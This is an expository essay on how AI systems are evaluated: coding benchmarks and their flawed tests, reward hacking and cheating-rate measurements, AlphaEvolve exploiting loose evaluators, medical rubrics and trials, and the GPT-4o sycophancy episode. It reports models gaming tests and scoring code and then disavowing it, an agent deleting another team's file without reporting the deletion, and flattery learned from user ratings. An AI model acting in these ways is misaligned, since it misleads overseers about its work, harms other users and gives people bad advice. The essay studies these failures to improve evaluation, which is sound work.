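The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after comments, and METR does not conclude that the models could not meet the standard. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally ask for. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may well be different now. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this evidence largely disappeared when it included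 only models that were the best available at their release.

### OpenAI's audits

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

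In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, the tests for a tool that draws diagrams of programs tried to load a function called `get_annotation`. The problem report never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used a different one would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the problem description. One of these problems came from a change that had fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The model received a description of only one fault but had to pass tests for all three. METR had found that the tests rejected a valid change in only one of 27 problems, but its sample was small, and OpenAI had picked problems that a model had trouble solving.

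The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed only these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem report did not specify, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. The problems and their solutions were public, and models had seen some of them in training. Gemini 3 Flash could recite one problem and its solution from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the problems in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

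OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80% must have passed some of the broken ones. It may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or the tests may have accepted an incomplete fix. In 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks, the main problem engineers named most often was that the tests covered too little.

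### FrontierCode and mergeability

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to put maintainers' standards into a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Every task has a list of criteria, some of which are *blockers* that a change must meet before the maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. A change that passes them all gets a weighted score, which also depends on less important criteria such as readability.

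Ordinary programs check as many of the criteria as possible. They test the software's behaviour and can limit which files a change may touch. They also run the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where those tests should fail, because a test that passes there can't be detecting the fault. Language models grade style and design. They also adapt the benchmark's tests to harmless differences, such as a function's name, so a case like `get_annotation` should no longer count against a good solution.

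One task asked for a new function to handle every warning that a program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. If somebody later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. A test of the program's present output could not have caught the defect, because the output is the same either way.

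Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which includes meeting unstated requirements that a model should infer. For example, a report may describe a fault in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same fault, and a thorough programmer would fix both. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found mistakes in unusual cases. The benchmark's standard is therefore probably stricter than the projects' own.

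Claude Opus 5.5 led the October results with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. Two weeks later, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its new Claude Fable 5.2. These numbers are average scores. A change that clears every blocker earns at most 100% and any other change earns nothing, so the share of changes that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as the average score. The eight models in Cognition's comparison were within 11 points of one another on the previous version, but the range grew to 28 points on the new one.

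Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that models cannot train on them. This also prevents outsiders from auditing the tasks as OpenAI audited SWE-bench, and the research group Epoch AI labels the entry *FrontierCode 1.1* in its benchmark directory "Not enough info". FrontierCode's results are also somewhat less certain than those of a mechanical check, because two language models, like two maintainers, may disagree about whether code is readable.

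### How training finds the holes

A hole in a test suite does little harm if nobody is likely to find it, but training makes finding it much more likely. Suppose a model solves a hard task properly in 0.1% of attempts and passes the tests with a trick in another 1%. Ten of every eleven rewarded attempts then use the trick, so training makes it more common. If the task is impossible as written, every rewarded attempt uses a trick. Faulty tests like those OpenAI found would therefore do more damage in training than in a benchmark, where they only distort a score. A learned score also has holes, and models find them during training in much the same way.

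Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) sets up programming problems in which a model could write the expected answers into its program or edit the test files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studies longer tasks in which models could skip a verification step or work out the answer from information found alongside the task. Models can generally identify this behavior as unwanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code and, when asked, disavowed such strategies. Explaining the task better may therefore not be enough to stop a model from exploiting a gap in the specification.

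On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often AI models cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan gives each model 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

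| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the tests alone can't explain such large differences. Training can evidently make cheating much rarer. But Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, thinks the rate should be very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day. If an agent had 20 chances a day and cheated independently on 0.8% of them, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a five-day week. At a rate of 4.1%, that chance would be over 98%.

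The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has its own measure, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least on it, at 11%, compared with 39% for the next best model and 78% for Grok. Both measures put Claude far below Grok, but neither gives a rate that a company could expect in its own work. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce the problem.

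### AlphaEvolve's search for higher scores

Some evaluators return a score instead of a pass or fail, and a system can search for outputs that raise it. AlphaEvolve, the Google system from the hexagon example, does this with programs. A language model writes altered versions of some of the best programs so far. The evaluator, ordinary code that the user normally supplies, runs and scores each version, and the best ones go into the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems.

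The programs usually search for an answer rather than contain one. Each has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer found so far. One slow, compute-heavy request to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

The paper gives the example of joining 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. A natural score is the number of lines minus a penalty for forbidden loops, but the outcome of the search depends heavily on how that penalty is calculated. The best legal arrangement has 175 lines. If the evaluator subtracted a flat 100 points from any arrangement with forbidden loops, joining every point to every other would give 1,225 lines and a score of 1,125, so the search would move towards a useless answer.

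Subtracting one point for each forbidden loop fixes this. If an arrangement has e lines and c forbidden loops, removing one line from each loop leaves a legal arrangement with at least e − c lines. The original arrangement scored e − c, so no illegal arrangement can score higher than the best legal one. The penalty also lets the search track progress toward a legal arrangement, which would be impossible if every illegal arrangement got the same very low score. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best with scores that improve gradually and sometimes struggles without them.

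They also found that the choice of evaluator strongly affects the results, and that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited a loose one. Typically, the evaluator tested a condition only at selected points when it should hold everywhere. For example, if a function has to stay positive between 0 and 1 and the evaluator checks every hundredth, the search may find a function that is positive at all 101 points but negative in between. Test suites have the same weakness, but a search for high-scoring functions will tend to find the gaps.

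A stricter evaluator can rule out negative values between the tested points. Suppose the function's slope is never steeper than 10. No point is more than 0.005 from a tested one, so the function can't fall more than 0.05 below the nearest tested value. If the evaluator requires at least 0.05 at all 101 tested points, passing proves that the function is not negative anywhere.

One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries also ended with a proof. The finite field Kakeya problem asks for a small set of points that contains a complete line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points where arithmetic wraps around as it does on a clock. With arithmetic modulo 3, the plane has nine points and the smallest such set has seven. AlphaEvolve found a general way to construct small sets in larger spaces. An evaluator can count the points only in the cases it runs, so the researchers gave the construction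 to another Google system, Deep Think, which proved that it works and derived a formula for the size of the sets. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean.

### Finding and closing the holes

Optimists can reply that such failures are easy to deal with. Anyone can rerun a program that returns an empty list, see what went wrong and add a check that catches it from then on. A good deal of evidence supports this. Cognition has each FrontierCode task's author act as a lazy or hostile programmer and try to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, and Devin then looks for further tricks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight recurring benchmark flaws drawn from past incidents and presents BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to look for them. In Gabor and colleagues' experiments, a language model was very good at recognizing clear cases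 of cheating, though extra hidden tests added little. OpenAI says that faulty evaluations are easier to detect than they were even a short time ago, because models can now inspect the tests.

SWE-bench shows how long checking a benchmark can take. Before publishing the Verified version, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. Its audit of that version appeared 18 months later, and in the meantime labs used the scores to advertise new models. OpenAI then recommended a replacement, which turned out to have faults in nearly a third of its tasks.

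Lenient tests are easy to miss because a pass gives nobody a reason to check the test. OpenAI's first audit covered problems that a model had trouble with, so it was better suited to finding tests that were too strict than ones that were too lenient. In the second audit, AI agents supervised by a researcher identified tests that covered too little in 4.1% of the benchmark, less than half the engineers' figure. The agents were weakest at finding this fault, which lets bad programs pass, though AI auditors will probably improve.

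Repairing a test does not change a model that has already learned to cheat on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that in August 2026, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model then cheated on other graded tasks. Elsewhere it behaved no worse than the normal model and, for instance, refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it it would be graded and making the grader visible. The limited spread of the habit is fairly encouraging, provided that the model does not come to see ordinary work as a graded task.

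Developers can rebuild a flawed evaluation environment and close the hole, as the optimists say, but some cheating does damage that a better test cannot undo. The agent that deleted another team's file did so in a simulation, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. TechRadar connects that incident with flaws in evaluation environments.

The reply works least well for the failures that maintainers care about most as models improve. The printed warnings in the FrontierCode task came out correctly every time, so there was no failure to reproduce. The problem became checkable only because a maintainer had foreseen it and written a criterion. METR's researchers acknowledged a related limit in one of their earlier benchmarks, writing that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments" in the tasks (quoted in Witkin,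 *Against the METR graph*). When a task does need such judgements, people may disagree about whether anything has failed. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had once merged, and no added test could show whether the merge or the rejection was right.

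## Health advice judged by physicians, rubrics and patient outcomes

Someone who judges medical advice usually can't see what happens to the patient who follows it. Researchers have used four standards, each closer to what patients want than the last: whether a model picks the right answer in an exam, whether its reply meets criteria that physicians wrote, whether people who consult it make the right decision, and whether patients get healthier. Models do well in exams, but a large randomized trial published in 2026 found no clear improvement in patients' health.

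### Exam answers

When a medical exam question describes a patient and offers five diagnoses, a program can mark the answer by comparing the chosen letter with a key. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rubrics Fail* that researchers first evaluated medical models this way, although real queries are open-ended and often have no verifiable answer.

Whoever writes an exam question has also done some of the medical reasoning by choosing which facts to mention. A person at home may write only that they have a bad headache, not knowing that it matters whether the pain came on suddenly.

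### HealthBench and its rubrics

OpenAI's HealthBench (May 2025) replaces the answer key with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one conversation. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Criteria carry positive points for desirable features and negative points for errors or dangers. Each concerns accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication or following instructions.

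A language model, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the scoring rule:

score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points

A model's result is its average score over all conversations, with a floor of 0.

Suppose a user's father takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. He hit his head an hour ago and feels fine, and the user asks whether he can take ibuprofen for the soreness. An invented rubric for this conversation, with 25 positive points, could look like this:

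| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to go to hospital today even though he feels fine | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Warning that ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding | +7 | Not met | Met |
| List of danger signs, such as vomiting or drowsiness | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
| Assurance that he can safely stay at home | −8 | Not met | Not met |
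| **Score** | | 13/25 = 0.52 | 15/25 = 0.60 |

Reply A is one sentence telling him to go to hospital. Reply B usefully explains ibuprofen and danger signs but never mentions going to hospital now. B scores higher, though most physicians would probably prefer A because a person on warfarin can bleed inside the skull for hours before feeling ill. If B also assured the family that he could stay at home, it would meet the negative criterion and its score would drop to 7/25, or 0.28.

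*ClinConsensus* calls this scoring compensatory because strengths in one place can make up for failures in another. FrontierCode's blockers prevent this in software. If the hospital advice were a blocker, B would score zero.

HealthBench Professional is a later set of 525 cases from clinicians' own conversations with AI models. The best published score listed in *MDIA* (May 2026) is 0.590, by OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. Labs have released stronger models since then, so the record is probably higher now. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant was close to the company's best models of the time on health. Averages can hide bad replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies.

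Reply length also complicates the comparison, because each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a positive criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores because reply length can influence automated grading.

### How far physicians and the grader agree

To test the grader, HealthBench's developers asked physicians to apply some of the criteria themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements. Usually two physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians marking criteria as met at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

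HealthBench measured agreement of 55% to 75% both between two physicians and between the model and a physician. The model is therefore about as good a substitute for a physician as another physician. This is impressive for a machine, but the standard is not very demanding.

Differences between physicians, such as unusual strictness, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. The odds of physicians disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked information or had ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing fuller cases could probably reduce disagreement a little, though missing information accounted for only about 3% of it.

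Borgohain and Mariathas also had three language models classify the criteria. By majority vote, the models labelled about 70% of them normative, meaning that they call for an opinion about what a reply should be like. Physicians disagreed slightly more on these criteria than on the others. The number of points each criterion is worth is also a value judgement. In the warfarin example, somebody decided that the hospital advice was worth 10 points and the ibuprofen warning 7. Testing whether the grader and physicians agree on which criteria a reply meets can't show whether those weights are right.

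A rubric that is right in one country can also be wrong in another. Hisada and colleagues worked with physicians to adapt 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, for example by replacing American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones. They then graded 18 models with both the adapted rubrics and plain translations. The models ranked roughly the same under both, but the verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked the same material again. Someone who looked only at the ranking would not notice that the translated rubric penalized some good advice.

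### Errors outside the rubric

Suppose Reply A also recommended 10 grams of paracetamol, a dangerous overdose, instead of the correct 1 gram. Its score would still be 0.52 because no criterion in the rubric mentions paracetamol.

Farrow and colleagues tested for this kind of failure on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark. They had OpenAI's o3 answer the questions, and another model planted one error in each reply, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of original and altered replies, and in 80% of their reviews they thought the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was that the original and altered replies got the same score.

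The researchers measured how often the original outscored the altered reply, counting a tie as half. A rubric that detected none of the errors would score 0.5. HealthBench did best, at 0.599, and HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question, was close to 0.5. The original scored higher in most pairs for only three of thirteen types of error. The rubrics were particularly poor at detecting wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds, which the clinicians agreed could matter.

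Adding a criterion for each known type of error raised the share of invented evidence the grader caught to 91%, but the grader also flagged many real studies as invented, especially recent ones. Farrow and colleagues also tried a system that looks up every claim online. It caught about 78% of the errors in a sample where the rubric had given both replies the same score, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original replies. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals.

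### Rubrics as training rewards

Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning where no checker exists. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward for a reply y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the stored answer, the formula gives the ordinary RLVR reward. The two methods are less alike than the formula makes them look, because with a rubric a language model usually has to decide each cⱼ.

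In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. A second model provided the reward by grading 16 attempts at each prompt. When the grader gave a simple mark out of ten, the trained model scored 23.9% on the test. Letting the grader compare each attempt with a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%. The score was 34.8% with the physicians' rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers. For both rubric results, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which generally worked better across the paper's experiments than adding up points with the formula.

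The rubrics clearly helped, but the training and the test used the same kind of standard, so an error that no rubric covers would have lost no points in either. Farrow and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which training on rubric rewards made replies more complete but less accurate. One would expect this if an extra sentence can earn points when it is relevant and usually loses none when it is false. Models learn to exploit loose test suites in the same way, but a health reply can't be run like code to reveal its errors.

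One partial remedy is to use mechanical checks for the parts that allow them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that used verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination produced better results than either method alone.

### What users do with the advice

Good advice helps only if the user describes the problem properly and acts on the answer. Oxford researchers led by Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi tested this in a randomized study of 1,298 people, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Participants read scenarios written by physicians, such as a severe headache after a night out, then identified the likely condition and chose what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used a language model, while a control group used web searches or whatever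 else they normally would.

When tested alone with the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either task.

*Study: AI chatbots may give unsafe medical advice*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that participants often didn't know what information to give the models. The models also mixed good recommendations with poor ones and gave different answers to similar questions. Most of the loss in accuracy was in naming the condition. Even on their own, the models were mediocre at choosing what action to take, so a user who followed their advice would often have chosen the wrong one.

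The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and newer models may well be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also imagining an illness. A real patient knows more about the symptoms but may be frightened or in pain.

A system that takes the medical history itself might avoid some of these difficulties. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study of AMIE, a Google chatbot that questioned 98 patients before their appointments at a Boston hospital. The clinicians who monitored the conversations never had to stop one for safety, though they flagged one hallucination and added clarifications in five cases. Patients liked the chatbot. The reported results cover safety and acceptability but not whether patients recovered.

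Hwang (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, also compared chatbots with ordinary care. In this pilot trial of 45 dialysis patients in South Korea, patients whose chatbot used their clinical details ended up with fewer unmet needs for information about medicines and diet than patients given a general chatbot. The difference between the personalized chatbot and ordinary care was not statistically significant, but 14 patients per group is too few to conclude much from that.

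### The Penda Health studies

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see *clinical officers*, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool, built on GPT-4o, checks the notes as the officer types. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer may open, and red for a warning the officer must acknowledge.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers who had the tool with officers who didn't, across 39,849 visits. Penda had randomly chosen which officers got it. A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

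Penda also called patients eight days after the visit, but about 60% did not respond. Among those who did, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The paper estimates that the tool prevents one treatment error in every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that physicians found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet about 96% of the patients who answered felt better. Most people who go to a clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician does, so recovery after a single visit is a weak measure of the quality of care.

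The error ratings also have weaknesses. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether there was a treatment error (kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The measured reduction in treatment errors was 13% with physicians' ratings but 22% with GPT-4.1's. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. The officers had revised their notes in response to one language model before another rated them.

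Patients' behaviour was an even worse guide. Of the patients given medicines that the physicians judged inappropriate, 7.9% went on to seek care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medicines. Some patients presumably wanted an antibiotic they didn't need and were satisfied when they got one. Judging officers by how few of their patients sought care elsewhere would therefore reward inappropriate prescribing.

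A proper trial later enrolled 9,691 patients at the same network between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't.

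The raw rate was therefore slightly higher with AI. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The balance between the AI and control groups differed widely across clinics, which probably explains why the raw rate was higher with AI but the adjusted odds were lower. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, and another contributed 90 and 585.

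Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits again preferred the work of officers with AI. The odds that they considered a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI as without it. The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, accurately reported this secondary result in the headline of its press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and the tool did not change how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever.

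It remains possible that better decisions produced slightly better health. The adjusted result amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from p₁ to p₂ at the usual level of significance, a simple trial needs this many patients in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a drop from 2.0% to 1.5% would require an n of about 10,800, more than twice what the trial had. The actual requirement is higher because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as death or hospitalization would take more than 100,000 patients.

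### Surrogate endpoints and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Physicians' ratings of health advice are a proxy for patient outcomes. Medical researchers call this kind of proxy a *surrogate endpoint*, a sign they measure in place of the outcome patients care about because it changes sooner or more often. Blood pressure, for example, often stands in for strokes. A surrogate can mislead even when the measurement is accurate and the theory behind it is sensible.

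Heart attacks often leave people with extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains why these beats became a target for treatment. They can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, so a drug that suppressed them seemed likely to save lives. The drugs flecainide and encainide did suppress the extra beats.

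The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing arrhythmias with drugs helped patients live longer. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that an interim analysis in 1989 found more deaths on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, than on placebo, and the investigators stopped giving them. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that this comparison included 1,498 patients. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). A later stage of the trial tested a third drug, moricizine, and also ended early because of deaths.

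A drug can affect survival by changing how often extra heartbeats occur and in other ways, but the surrogate captures only the first of these. These drugs act on the heart's electrical system, and in hearts with scars or a poor blood supply they could apparently trigger the fatal rhythms they were supposed to prevent.

A smaller trial of another such drug, lorcainide, shows how a surrogate can look better because patients have died. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for measurement had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 people who started on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo, and patients who had died could not be measured for arrhythmias. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective antiarrhythmic drug, and noted that they had not designed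 the study to evaluate survival.

Doctors can also apply the result of a good trial too broadly. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning against flecainide from the CAST trial to kinds of heart disease the trial had not covered.

Reviewers attributed no serious adverse event in the Penda trial to the AI tool, so the trial showed no harm like that in CAST, though it was too small to rule out rare harms. Physicians' ratings of real visits are also much more closely tied to patients' health than HealthBench scores, which depend only on the text of a reply. *MDIA* describes such benchmarks as technical proxies that are no substitute for trials.

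### Slow facts and value judgements

CAST took two years to produce its first result, but its criterion was simple. Whether a patient is alive after ten months is a matter of record, and any two people who check will agree. This criterion is too slow and expensive to use as a reward for millions of practice attempts, but it is not value-laden. Larger trials and better medical records can supply more facts about patient outcomes. Once researchers have established such a fact, a developer can store it and check AI answers against it.

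People would still disagree about other parts of good care even if every result were available immediately. Suppose a 78-year-old woman with cancer can choose between a harsh treatment and a mild one. Trials can show that patients like her survive an average of 24 months on the harsh treatment, much of it exhausted or in hospital, and 15 months on the mild one, mostly well and at home.

Health economists often compare such options by giving each month a weight from 0 (no better than being dead) to 1 (full health). If a month on the mild treatment has a weight of 0.9, that treatment is worth 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 healthy months. The harsh treatment is better only if its months have a weight above 13.5/24, or about 0.56. Surveys can find other people's average weight, but hers may be different. She may also care especially about the month of her granddaughter's wedding. Theories of well-being also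 differ on what the weight should measure.

Criteria that look purely medical involve a similar judgement. For example, a person with mild chest pain might ask whether to go to hospital. If p is the probability of a heart attack, L the harm of missing one and C the burden of an unnecessary visit, going is worthwhile roughly when p × L is greater than C. Research can improve the estimate of p, but somebody has to decide how many unnecessary visits are acceptable to catch one heart attack. A physician who puts L at 200 times C will send people to hospital when p is above 0.5%, and one who puts it at 50 times C will wait until p is above 2%. They will give opposite advice to a patient with a 1% risk, even though they agree on the facts.

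The right action in each Oxford scenario depends on a threshold like this, and so do the 10 points for hospital advice in the warfarin rubric. HealthBench's developers, whom Borgohain and Mariathas quote, list risk tolerance among the reasons physicians disagree about replies.

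## Chatbots trained on user approval

When a user asks a chatbot whether to quit a job, or who was right in a quarrel, they can't look up the answer, and usually no expert will grade the reply. But the user can rate it, as ChatGPT's users do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings are plentiful, cost little to collect, and come from the people the chatbot is supposed to help. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model trained partly on such ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

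Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, which includes undeserved praise and agreement with users who are wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines a sycophantic model as one that exploits quirks in the people who judge it, so that its answers look better without being better.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models with several rewards at once, based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment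 was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the total is the main reward plus w times the ratings reward, the frank reply scores 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w. The frank reply scores higher when w is below 0.5. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main reward for the frank reply is still 0.2 higher.

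Three of OpenAI's main tests of the update were relevant to this fault. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage, and they seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI told these testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some still said the model felt slightly off.

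None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against good test results, and it went with the results. But the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The test showed that the model won the immediate approval it had been trained to win.

The update reached users on Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". OpenAI acknowledged more serious faults, such as validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24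 hours.

The update met the criterion of user approval in a short trial. It did not meet the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy, or the criterion behind that rule, that advice should be good for the person who gets it. A user can rate a reply within seconds, long before finding out whether quitting a job on its advice was a mistake. OpenAI published no figures on how many people acted on bad advice that weekend. The company noticed the fault quickly because the flattery was so crude, and a subtler version might well have lasted longer.

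OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat faults in a model's general behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

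### Flattering advice about quarrels

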